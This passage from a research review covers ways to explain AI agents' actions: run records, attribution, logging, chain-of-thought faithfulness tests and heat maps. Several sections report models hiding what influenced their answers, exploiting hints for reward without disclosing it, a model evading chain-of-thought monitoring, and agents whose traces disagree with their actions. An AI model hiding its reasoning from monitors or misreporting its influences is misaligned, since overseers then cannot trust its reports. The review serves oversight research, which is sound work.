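Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has produced other explanation methods. Some summarise an agent's behaviour by showing what it does in selected situations. Others split the reward it expects into separate sources, which could show, for example, that a delivery robot chose a longer route because it was safer. Baier and colleagues note that attribution can show which features influenced a learned agent's action but not how the action serves its long-term goal. They argue that XAI neglected such questions partly because an influential programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, focused on systems that make single decisions.

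These older methods do not transfer easily to language-model agents. A planning program has an explicit model of what each action requires and changes, so a causal link is a fact about the plan. A language-model agent may write a plan in its reasoning trace, but the plan may not have guided its actions.

### An experiment with records of runs

To analyze the record, a person or another model reads what the agent did and marks the problems. This requires no access to the agent's model and no further runs. The main evidence comes from Chaduvula and colleagues, who compared this approach with attribution.

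They began with two classifiers that sort job postings into IT and other jobs. To measure how stable the explanations were, they altered the inputs slightly and calculated the rank correlation between the word importance rankings before and after. It was 0.86 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted word counts, and 0.61 for a small neural network. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. For example, a method that always ranked the words alphabetically would be perfectly stable but wouldn't show which words influenced the classifier.

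They then turned to agents. One using o4-mini attempted the 50 airline tasks, from the benchmark TAU-bench Airline, and one using GPT-4.1 attempted the 33 web tasks, from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each record and flagged violations of six rubrics. For each rubric r, let fᵣ be 1 if GPT-5 flagged the run and y be 1 if the run succeeded. The study reports two ratios:

prevalence ratio = P(fᵣ = 1 | y = 0) / P(fᵣ = 1 | y = 1)

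risk ratio = P(y = 1 | fᵣ = 1) / P(y = 1 | fᵣ = 0)

The prevalence ratio compares how common a flag is in failed and successful runs. The risk ratio compares the success rates of runs with and without the flag. The airline results were:

| Rubric | What GPT-5 checked | Flagged, failed runs | Flagged, successful runs | Prevalence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking consistency | The agent's picture of the situation stayed coherent | 0.526 | 0.194 | 2.7 |
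| Plan adherence | It kept to a coherent plan | 0.211 | 0.129 | 1.6 |
| Intent alignment | Its actions fitted the stated goal | 0.632 | 0.419 | 1.5 |
| Error awareness and recovery | It noticed and recovered from failures | 0.684 | 0.677 | 1.0 |
| Tool choice accuracy | It chose the best tool for each subtask | 0.263 | 0.290 | 0.9 |
| Tool correctness | It called tools with valid parameters | 0.316 | 0.452 | 0.7 |

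State tracking stood out because runs with that flag had a success rate of 0.375, compared with 0.735 for runs without it, a risk ratio of 0.51. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that small inconsistencies, such as a constraint that no longer applies, build up until a late tool call cannot be undone.

Flags for tool correctness were more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues think these flags may capture minor errors that agents recover from, perhaps while attempting more complex tool use.

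To include attribution in the comparison, they reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one per rubric. They then trained a logistic regression model to predict success from those values and applied SHAP to the model. Intent alignment had the highest average SHAP score at 0.473, followed by state tracking at 0.422 and tool correctness at 0.415.

### How much the experiment proves

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs, but their experiment does not test this. They applied SHAP to a small model that predicts success from GPT-5's labels, not to the agent. Those labels do not include the tool calls, their results or the order of events, so SHAP could not have located a faulty step. Chaduvula and colleagues themselves say that the SHAP scores explain the small model's predictions rather than the cause of a particular failure.

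The study also had no independent list of faults to check GPT-5's flags against, so it does not establish how often reading the record finds the right step. GPT-5 may also have flagged more problems in some runs because it could see from the record that they had ended badly, which by itself would create a link between flags and failure.

The published counts are also inconsistent. The table of runs lists 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but the rubric rates match 31 successes and 19 failures. For example, the state-tracking rates of 0.526 and 0.194 correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. If three of those 31 runs were actually failures, the state-tracking flag would still be more common in failures, but the prevalence ratio could be between 2.1 and 5.5, depending on how many of the three were flagged.

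The sample is also small. Fisher's exact test on the counts behind those rates gives about a 3% chance of a gap at least this large if state-tracking flags were unrelated to failure. With six independent rubrics, the chance of at least one such gap by luck is about 15%.

The AssistantBench results are weaker still, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. GPT-5 flagged tool-choice violations in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the study calls these violations "hard blockers". Even if the flag were unrelated to success, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged. The study also calls plan-adherence violations hard blockers, based on one flagged run.

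State tracking is still a sensible place for a developer to look first when an airline agent fails. But the paper's abstract overstates the evidence when it says that state-tracking problems reduce the probability of success by 49%. The figure is a relative difference between two groups of runs, and harder tasks could cause both the lost state and the failure. To test whether lost state causes failure, researchers would need to correct the agent's state partway through a run and see whether the agent then succeeds.

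### Why explanations of the parts do not add up

Zhu and colleagues ask how a developer could combine a heat map of the page, the model's attention weights and a log of tool calls to find out why a run failed. They present no experiment, but their argument identifies real gaps.

The results have no common unit. The heat map scores pixels, the attention weights apply to tokens and the log lists events, so the developer cannot tell whether looking at the wrong fare mattered more than choosing the wrong tool. Qian and colleagues' method partly solves this by measuring memories, messages and tool results on one scale, the change in the action's log-probability. In principle, a screenshot could be measured the same way. But their runs and those of Chen and colleagues contained only text, so neither study shows whether this would work when an image and the page text overlap, as they do in the fare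 example.

Errors also spread over time, as the misread date described earlier did. Zhu and colleagues point out that correctly explaining each step would still not explain why the whole run failed. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy dropped for more distant causes, which suggests that current attribution methods do not yet solve this problem.

The agent's state includes information that it stored but did not use. If the user once asked the agent never to buy promoted fares, and the agent failed to retrieve that memory, the missing instruction could be the best explanation of the click on C. Attribution would give the instruction no score, because the model never received it. Zhu and colleagues point out that current tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored.

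Explanations also need to separate a tool call from its result. AgentSHAP gives one score to a whole tool, and Chen and colleagues treat each call and its result as a single component. Neither method can distinguish a badly written search from a good search that returned bad data, although a developer would fix these problems in different places.

Zhu and colleagues add that a system serving many users at once can produce thousands of explanations of individual components, with no clear way to tell which belong to the failed request. This problem looks easier to solve than the others. A request number on every log entry would separate most of the explanations, though it would not show whether one request had slowed or disrupted another.

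Verification is the hardest gap to overcome because the true causes of an agent's actions are known for few runs. Qian and colleagues relied on annotators' judgement, while Chen and colleagues and Chaduvula and colleagues relied on labels from language models. Zhu and colleagues propose building test systems with deliberate faults. For example, a developer could program an agent to prefer any fare with a badge, have it write a plausible reason for each click, and test which explanation methods identify the badge as the cause.

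## Recording the run and writing the text account

A developer cannot restart an agent from a step that nobody saved, or test the effect of a badge without the screenshot. Before the run starts, someone has to decide what to store without knowing which action will later need explaining. A useful rule from Raza and colleagues is that the people who need to check the agent should be able to observe anything that can influence what it does later.

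### What to store

For an agent that works on a screen, the rule covers at least these items:

| Item | Detail that is easy to lose | Effect of losing it in the fare example |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The exact image the model received, after any resizing or cropping | Nobody can tell whether the model could have read the badge |
| Text | The whole prompt, including standing instructions, after any cuts to save space | The software may have cut the refund condition before the click |
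| Tool calls | Arguments, results and errors as separate entries | A badly written search looks the same as a good search with bad results |
| Memory | What the agent wrote, searched for and retrieved, and what else the store held | An old instruction never to buy promoted fares disappears from view |
| Actions | The coordinates of a click and the page element under them | The only evidence for "clicked C" is the agent's own statement |
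| Model and settings | The exact version, sampling temperature, token limits and tool descriptions | A replay may run on a different model |
| Time | When the software captured, sent and acted on each item | The page may have changed before the click |

A text-only log takes little space and is easy to search, but in the fare example it would omit the badge, and readers would see no sign that anything was missing.

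Saving a screenshot solves this only if it is the image the model received. Software often shrinks screenshots before sending them, so a badge a person can read on the full-size page may have been illegible in the model's version. The record should hold the image as sent, its position in the prompt, and any image the model produced while reasoning.

The exact model version matters because providers can change a model without changing its name. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, mentions a hint that changed its answer. The result was 74.8%, while an earlier study had found 39%. Young saved the raw reasoning, the answer, the model's identifier, the provider and the time of every response, but still could not rule out that the model had changed between the two studies. (They also used different hints and scoring criteria.)

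The browser, the agent's software and the model provider may each run on a different machine, so their timestamps may not agree. If the browser's clock is two seconds slow, the log can place a click before the screenshot that led to it. Stamping every event from one clock avoids this, and a running event number is a useful backup. The log should also record the time of each screenshot separately. If the software captures the page at 10:02:14, the site reorders its fares at 10:02:16, and the agent clicks at 10:02:18 where C used to be, the click lands on B. Without those times, it would look as if the agent had made a bad decision, when in fact the page had changed.

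A record this complete will contain names, card details and passport numbers. Raza and colleagues recommend showing different people different amounts of it, and point out that the GDPR limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. For screenshots, it is safer to blur only the copies readers see and restrict access to the originals, because a blurred image is no longer the one the model received.

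### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Raza and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet that would bundle such material for each outcome. Chaduvula and colleagues divide the packet into an explanation artefact, which a person reads, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of how far to trust it. The middle column below follows their example of an agent that books flights. The last column adds what a screenshot would need.

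| Part of the packet | Text-based agent | Additions for a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation artefact | An account linking each reasoning step to an action | A copy of the screenshot with the relevant region marked |
| Linked evidence and context | The user's request, observations, tool arguments and results, retrieved documents and changes of state | The unmarked image as sent, the coordinates of the region and the time of capture |
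| Verification signals | Rubric flags, and checks on whether a replay gives the same result | A check that the region really contains the badge, and a replay without the badge |

The unmarked image is the most important addition. Raza and colleagues print an example packet for an agent that answers a question about an image, and the image appears in it only as a hash. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing one pixel changes the code. It can show that a stored screenshot is unaltered, but nobody can rebuild a lost screenshot from it. Also, if the software hashes the full-size screenshot and then sends the model a smaller one, the check will pass for an image the model never received.

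Raza and colleagues also describe a gate that checks the packet before the system releases the outcome. The gate requires valid signatures, matching hashes, and agreement between the plan and the recorded steps beyond a set threshold. Any measured disparity between groups of people must also stay below a limit. If a check fails, the system alerts a person and rolls the action back. For the fare agent, such a gate would make most sense just before payment. But the gate checks integrity more than truth, because a signature shows who issued the packet and that nobody has changed it since. A false reason with a valid signature would pass.

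### Why the reasoning trace is a self-report

A written explanation can draw on the agent's reasoning trace, which already consists of sentences about the task. A language model generates these sentences like any other text, one token at a time, based on what came before. This process doesn't compare a statement such as "C arrives earliest" with the computation that leads to the click.

The trace can still affect the click, because the model uses it when generating the action. But the model can also use the screenshot directly, so the badge could make a click on C more likely without appearing in the trace. Raza and colleagues advise treating an agent's answers about its own reasoning as hypotheses and testing them by intervention.

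Researchers test how much traces leave out by planting a cue in a question and checking whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. According to Young, their cues included patterns in the position of the answers and suggestions from supposed experts. The cues changed the models' answers, but the traces did not mention them.

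*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. The researchers planted six types of hint in multiple-choice exam questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this in their traces less than 2% of the time.

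### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. The score is

mention rate = |influenced and mentioned| / |influenced|

Across 10,276 influenced answers, the rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relation to model size. A language-model judge produced these figures. A different automatic classifier gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same answers, so the scoring method alone can change the result by about 13 points.

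How often models mentioned a hint also depended on its type. They mentioned a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Some of that gap may be noise, because each question ran only once with each hint. A few answers probably switched by chance, so there was no influence to mention. Chance switches would lower the rate most for the earlier-conversation hint, which changed only about 11% of answers.

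A log that keeps only the agent's final message will lose most mentions of the hint. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the information. A more ordinary reading is that the final answer is short and nobody asked for a list of influences.

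Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure, with 11 models mentioning a planted hint in 20.7% of trials. This is not comparable with Young's rate, because it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. Mehta's attempts to raise the figure are more informative:

- Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%).
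- Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%. But the same instruction led models to report hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points.

Telling the fare agent to list everything that influenced it could therefore make it report badges that played no part, and might also change which fare it picks. Mehta also found that nearly all models, when asked afterwards, said they had noticed the hint. Those answers are weak evidence that they had, because the models also readily reported hints that did not exist.

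The badge is a harder case than most of these hints because it is visual and points to the right answer. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that models that read images rarely mention subtle visual cues, compared with explicit cues in text, even when the models are trained for reasoning. Young cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern extends to agents, we can infer very little from the fare agent's silence about a badge on the correct fare.

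An agent's trace can also disagree with its action. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) examines such gaps in agents that operate phones. The fare agent, for example, might choose C in its reasoning and then click B. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend comparing intentions with actions, which would catch this mismatch, provided the record stores the two as separate entries.

Newer models may make the trace even less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September, describes the model as less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect a behaviour by reading the chain of thought, which requires less than a full account of the behaviour's causes. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The overview gives no figures, and OpenAI notes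 that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The overview also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

Part of the concern is that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until people can no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

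### Building an account from the record

If the trace is only a self-report, a written explanation needs to rest on something firmer. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, by Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome, sets out a method that ties every statement to an entry in the record. It works in these steps:

1. **Clean up the record.** Software converts the log into a standard sequence of steps and labels each entry as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. What the agent wrote stays separate from what its tools returned.
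2. **Split the goal into requirements.** A language model breaks the request into conditions that someone could check one at a time. For the fare agent, these would be a price under $400, a refundable ticket and the earliest arrival among the fares that qualify.
3. **Find commitments and evidence.** At each step, a language model judges whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled. This is the *behavioural commitment*. The model also looks for *internal evidence*, in what the agent wrote, and *external evidence*, in what the tools returned. It has to cite a specific entry for each finding.
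4. **Check the citations.** Fixed rules discard any citation to an entry that does not exist or is of the wrong type. A sentence from the agent's notes, for example, cannot count as external evidence.
5. **Label each requirement.** The commitment and the two kinds of evidence can each be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Ordinary code assigns the label.
6. **Write the account.** A language model turns the resulting report into prose. It may refer only to items in the report, and it never works from the raw log.

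The table applies the eight labels to the requirement that the ticket be refundable.

| Treated as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | The page lists C as refundable, the agent notes this and clicks C |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | The agent writes that C is refundable and clicks it, but no tool result supports this |
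| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | The page lists C as refundable, and the agent clicks it without comment |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | Nothing about refunds has come up, and the agent goes to look for the rules |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent clicks C with nothing about refunds in the record |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | The agent has written that C is refundable but keeps checking |
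| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | The page lists C as refundable, but the agent keeps checking |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | The page and the agent's notes agree, but the agent keeps checking |

Vineis and colleagues count the top four combinations as consistent and the bottom four as mismatches. Counting Self Grounded as consistent is questionable, because if the agent invented the claim that C is refundable, that invention would serve as the evidence. The separate label at least lets a reader find such cases, and it would be sensible to treat them as warnings when the agent spends money.

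The basic citation check also has a gap. It establishes only that a cited entry exists and is of the right type, so a tool result about baggage fees could pass as evidence of a refund. An optional test of whether the cited text implies the requirement closes this gap, and a designer should probably leave it on.

### How well the method worked

Vineis and colleagues tried the method on 548 records of agents answering questions. Three agents each attempted 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, and two of them also attempted 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents. One agent, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another, plan-and-act, makes a plan, acts on it and then reflects. Records for the third came from TRAIL, a public collection.

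They compared the full method with two alternatives that used the same language model. In direct prompting, the model read the raw record and explained it in one step. In the other, the model filled in the whole structured report from a single prompt, and the same narrator then turned that report into prose.

The full method produced an account for all 548 records. Direct prompting failed on 99 of them (18.1%), even with 20 attempts at each. Its failure rate was highest for ReAct on GAIA, at 34.5%. These rates overstate the weakness of direct prompting, because some raw records were too long for the researchers' free Gemini plan. When the model filled in a report from a single prompt, it received the cleaned-up record and failed only 2.6% of the time. A paid plan or a cleaner input might remove many of the failures.

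To test fidelity, human annotators built reference reports by hand for 32 of the records. The score is the share of requirements, summed over all steps, that a generated report got right:

fidelity = Σₜ matchedₜ / Σₜ requirementsₜ

A whole entry is scored as an error if even one field is wrong, for example because it cites the wrong piece of evidence.

| Agent | Full method | Report from a single prompt |
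|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 0.644 | 0.046 |

TRAIL may have scored lower because its records contain less external evidence to cite. They mostly contain the agent's reasoning and do not show explicit calls to external tools. Length does not explain the difference, since all eight TRAIL records had ten steps or fewer, and the full method scored higher on the other agents' records of that length. This explanation is a guess, because there are only eight TRAIL records and they come from a different agent.

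People also rated the written accounts. The table shows the share of positive ratings, which for faithfulness include "partially agree".

| Criterion | Full method (32 accounts) | Report from a single prompt (31) | Direct prompting (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the record | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| Contains the essential information | 94% | 48% | 73% |
| Satisfactory overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |

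Both approaches produced an account for 26 records, and each pair of accounts was compared on four criteria. The full method scored higher than direct prompting in 80 of the 104 comparisons, tied in 23 and lost one. The sample covers only 12 questions, but a result this lopsided is very unlikely to be chance.

Reports from a single prompt had fidelity scores below 0.1, yet people judged 87% of the accounts based on them to be at least partly faithful. Many of those reports must have contained small errors that lowered their scores under the strict scoring but were left out of the accounts or hardly mattered there. The main fault of these accounts was leaving things out. Direct prompting was more dangerous because its accounts often seemed complete even when they were wrong about the run.

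A language-model judge was poor at detecting this. Of the 23 directly prompted accounts that both the judge and a person rated for overall quality, the judge approved 83% and the person 22%. The judge did much better on the narrower task of comparing accounts with the full method's structured report, where it flagged 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the record. Anyone using a model to check explanations at scale should give it specific claims and a reference to compare them with, rather than ask it whether the explanation is good.

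### Faithful to the record, but not necessarily to the cause

Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can explain only what the record contains and that they tested it only on question answering. Their own two agents used tools such as web search, a calculator and a PDF reader. Nobody has shown that the method works for agents that click through web pages, where much of the evidence is in images.

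With a text-only log, the method could even mislead. In the earlier variation, where the user rules out promoted fares and the agent clicks B, the click treats the "not promoted" requirement as settled. The evidence is in the screenshot, which nobody saved. Unless the agent happened to mention the badge, the method would label the requirement Ungrounded and report that the agent acted without evidence, even though the agent had followed the instruction correctly.

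Storing the screenshot would fix that case but not the original one, where the user never mentioned promotion. The badge there corresponds to no requirement, so it has no place in the report. Price, refund condition and arrival time would all be rated Fully Grounded or Externally Grounded. A behavioural commitment records only that the click *fits* a requirement, so a reader cannot tell from the report which of the possible causes led to the click. None of the tests above changed anything in a run to see whether the agent would act differently, so the high ratings concern only faithfulness to the record.

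An account can be worded to stay within this limit. For the fare agent, it might read: "You asked for a refundable fare under $400 with the earliest arrival. The page listed two refundable fares under $400: B, arriving at 12:40, and C, arriving at 11:15. The agent clicked C and wrote that it was the earliest refundable fare. C also had a 'Recommended' badge, and we have not tested whether the badge affected the choice." Each sentence about the run refers to something in the record, and the agent's reason is reported as something the agent wrote.

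## Making the visual and other non-text parts

The written account of the fare agent ends with a badge whose effect nobody has tested. The obvious addition is the screenshot with a box around the badge, which would show only that the badge was on the page. Other pictures suggest more and take more work to justify.

| Form | How to make it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
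| Heat map over a screenshot or camera frame | Hide or blur one region at a time and measure the change in the model's output, or compute gradients | Regions that affect the output | What the agent used the region for |
| Boxes around elements | Draw them from click coordinates, attribution scores or the agent's own list | Which item a sentence refers to | Whether the item affected the action |
| Before-and-after frames | Take the stored screenshots from either side of an action | What changed on the screen | Why the agent acted |
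| Timeline or graph of the run | Plot the stored events by time, or link each step to the results it used | Order, delays, and where an error entered | Whether an earlier step caused a later one |
| Reward bars | Build an agent that estimates each source of reward separately | The trade-off between two options | How the agent reached its estimates |
| Edited image | Change the page or scene until the action changes | One change that alters the action | Other changes that would do the same |

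The caption should name the source of a box, because boxes that look identical can rest on different evidence. A box drawn from click coordinates comes directly from the record. In *BTL-UI* (2025), the agent lists up to five relevant elements with their coordinates before it acts, so boxes drawn from that list are self-reports, like a reasoning trace. *Chart the Invisible* (2026) describes software that draws numbered boxes on each screenshot before the agent receives it, to mark areas that probably scroll. Those boxes are part of the agent's input and may affect the click. In *ScaleCUA* (2025), a model receives the screenshot with the selected element marked, a close-up of that element and the resulting screen, and has to suggest a reason for the operation. That reason will tend to match the picture whether or not it is the real one.

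Before-and-after frames can be made from stored screenshots alone, but two identical frames can have several causes. *Tactile* (2026) points out that a screenshot usually doesn't show whether a control is enabled, selected or in focus. If the frames are identical after a click, a viewer can't tell from them whether the click missed the button or hit a disabled one. The page's data about the element can show which happened, if it was stored.

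An arrow between two steps in a graph can mean "came after" or "used the result of", and many readers will assume the second. It is safer to draw an arrow only where the later step contains data from the earlier one.

Reward bars and edited images both come from research on game-playing and other learned agents. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, mention them as alternatives to heat maps. Reward decomposition, which they credit to Juozapaitis and colleagues, treats the value of action a in state s as a sum over sources of reward c:

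Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a delivery robot scores the short route at −4 for time and −6 for collision risk, and the long route at −7 and −1. It chooses the long route because the total is higher (−8 rather than −10), and a bar chart of the scores shows that it gave up 3 points of time for 5 points of safety. The chart explains the choice only if the agent computed those scores when it chose. Language-model agents generally don't, so if someone asks one to score its options afterwards, the chart will show the agent's self-report, even though it looks like a measurement.

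Olson and colleagues used a generative network to produce edited images of game states in which the agent takes a different action. For a web page, a developer can edit the code and render the page again. If the fare agent reliably clicks B once the badge moves to B, the two screenshots side by side are better evidence that the badge affects its choice than a heat map would be.

### Building a heat map step by step

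An early method for agents comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Their agents learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The method blurs one spot at a time and measures how much the agent's preferences among its actions change:

1. Take the current frame I, an 80 × 80 greyscale image, and make a blurred copy A.
2. Choose a location (i, j) and build a mask M that is strongest there and fades out along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
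3. Mix the two images, multiplying pixel by pixel: I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M. The result is the original frame with one soft-edged blurry spot.
4. Run the network on both versions and compare the logits π, the raw action scores that the network turns into probabilities: S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².
5. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 locations, then enlarge the grid of scores and lay it over the frame as colour.

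If the logits for up, stay and down are (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) before the blur and (1.0, 0.5, 0.0) after it, the differences are 1, 0 and −1, and S = ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a plain grey square adds edges and colour not in the scene. They made a second map the same way for the agent's estimate of its future reward.

They used logits because the maps came out sharper than with probabilities. But if a blur raises all three logits by 1, S is 1.5 even though every action keeps the same probability. A region can therefore be bright even when blurring it would not affect what the agent does.

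The maps can also miss information that an agent holds in memory. In the maps for Pong, the agent's own paddle was bright as the ball approached, but the ball was not. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent and barely needed to watch the ball. That may be right, but these agents also had a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. An agent that remembers where the ball was and how fast it was moving loses little when one frame is blurred. Screen agents also carry earlier screenshots and notes forward, so a dark region in the map of the latest screenshot does not mean that the agent ignored what was there.

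The best evidence for the method came from a test in which the cause of the agents' behavior was known. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that showed an expert player's most likely move, and trained agents to predict that player's moves. Control agents saw random hint pixels. Both groups played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but the heat maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested.

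The maps also helped find bugs. The heat map for a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent showed little response to the ghosts chasing it, so the researchers checked the game's rewards. They found that the agent lost no points for being caught, which was a plausible reason for the weak response.

### What happened when researchers tested the stories

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on game-playing agents to see how other researchers used such maps. They found 46 claims based on heat maps in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

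Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. A blur produces a frame the game could never display, so they changed the game's state instead. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the details directly, and had the game draw the new frame.

The first claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The map was bright around a gap in the wall, which fits a popular idea that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. The brightness didn't follow the tunnel when it moved, as it should have if the idea were true in general. Shifting the bricks to the left made the tunnel less bright, and shifting them to the right made it brighter. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either.

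The second claim came from Amidar, a maze game, where the displayed score was often as bright in the heat maps as the player's character. This suggested that the agent may have used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, and it did worst with random numbers, but the heat maps hardly changed. Across the tests, the change in brightness correlated only weakly with the change in reward, between 0.04 and 0.27.

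The third claim was that nearby enemies are brighter because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness. But in their table, one of the five enemies has a correlation of −0.28 over 1,000 frames, which is far too strong to be chance. (Another printed value, −0.298, doesn't fit its p-value and looks like a misplaced decimal point.) When the researchers moved the enemies, though, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

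They conclude that heat maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. The results cast more doubt on people's interpretations of the maps than on the maps themselves. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how. In Breakout, the agent may have treated a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right. If so, the maps were accurate, and the mistake was to assume that the agent had the same concept of a tunnel as a person does. The experiments cover only two predictable games and one training method.

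Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim so that an experiment could disprove it, by stating what is bright, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow. For the fare agent, the claim might be: "The badge is bright because the agent has learned to prefer promoted fares, so it will click whichever fare has the badge." Moving the badge to B tests this. The edit has to change only the badge. If deleting it also makes row C shorter and moves the fares below, the developer can't tell which change affected the agent's behaviour.

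### Heat maps for agents that operate screens

Little published work covers heat maps for screen agents. The most direct evidence comes from *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the study on long text-only runs. It uses AgentCPM-GUI, a model that reads a screenshot, writes out its reasoning and then outputs a click.

Their method divides the screenshot into regions and looks for small sets of regions that account for the output. Each set S gets a score:

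F(S) = Σⱼ p(zⱼ | only S visible) + Σⱼ [1 − p(zⱼ | S hidden)]

Here zⱼ is the j-th token of the thinking and the action. The first sum is high if S is enough to produce the output, and the second is high if the output depends on S. The first sum helps when either of two causes is enough for the click, because it is high for each cause even though hiding only one has no effect.

The sums cover the agent's thinking as well as its action, and the thinking is usually much longer. If the fare agent wrote three sentences about arrival times and then clicked C because of the badge, the arrival times would probably dominate the map. To explain the click, a developer should score its tokens separately.

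Chen and colleagues trained four versions of the model and checked whether the strongest part of each map fell on the correct screen element. They describe a 936-task study, but the test set probably had 65 tasks, because the overall rates for correct clicks and for maps on the target are all multiples of 1/65 (84.61% is 55 out of 65, for example). The counts in the table assume 65 tasks.

| Training | Correct clicks | Map on the target | Correct clicks with the map elsewhere |
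|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 55 | 53 | 4 |
| Examples with areas outside the target hidden or blurred | 56 | 55 | 3 |
| Rewards for correct clicks | 57 | 50 | 8 |
| Examples, with a penalty for maps that fall elsewhere | 58 | 56 | 2 |

The best and worst versions differ by only three clicks, and Chen and colleagues trained each version only once, so the ranking means little. The last column shows that every version sometimes clicked correctly while its map pointed somewhere else, most often when training rewarded only the click. Those cases could be lucky shortcuts, legitimate use of a nearby label, or faults in the map.

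The last row also needs care because training penalised the model for maps that fell outside the target, and the evaluation drew its maps with the same method. Once a developer has trained a model to produce maps that look right, those maps are no longer independent evidence that the agent uses the right information. Chen and colleagues warn that overlap with the target does not prove what caused a click.

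### Speech, motion and the inside of robot models

Someone working next to a robot may have no screen to look at. Speech lets them keep their eyes on the robot, but they can't reread it, so speech suits a single short reason. Pointing identifies an object that has no convenient name, but it may not show which of two neighbouring cups the robot is pointing at. A robot can also replay a movement slowly, such as the half second before its arm stopped short of the cup. It should use the stored joint positions, because a newly generated movement might not reproduce the fault.

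Augmented reality overlays graphics on a view of the real scene, so it can show a robot's planned path, or an area the robot treated as an obstacle, at its actual location. The graphics must be aligned precisely, because an overlay that is a few centimetres off can mark the wrong object, such as a neighbouring cup.

These forms can present a reason only after someone has found it. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models produce movements as tokens, while others have an added component that outputs continuous values, as *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) describes. The token method used for the screen agent does not apply directly to continuous movements. A researcher would have to measure something else, such as how far the gripper's planned position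 shifts when a region of the camera image is hidden.

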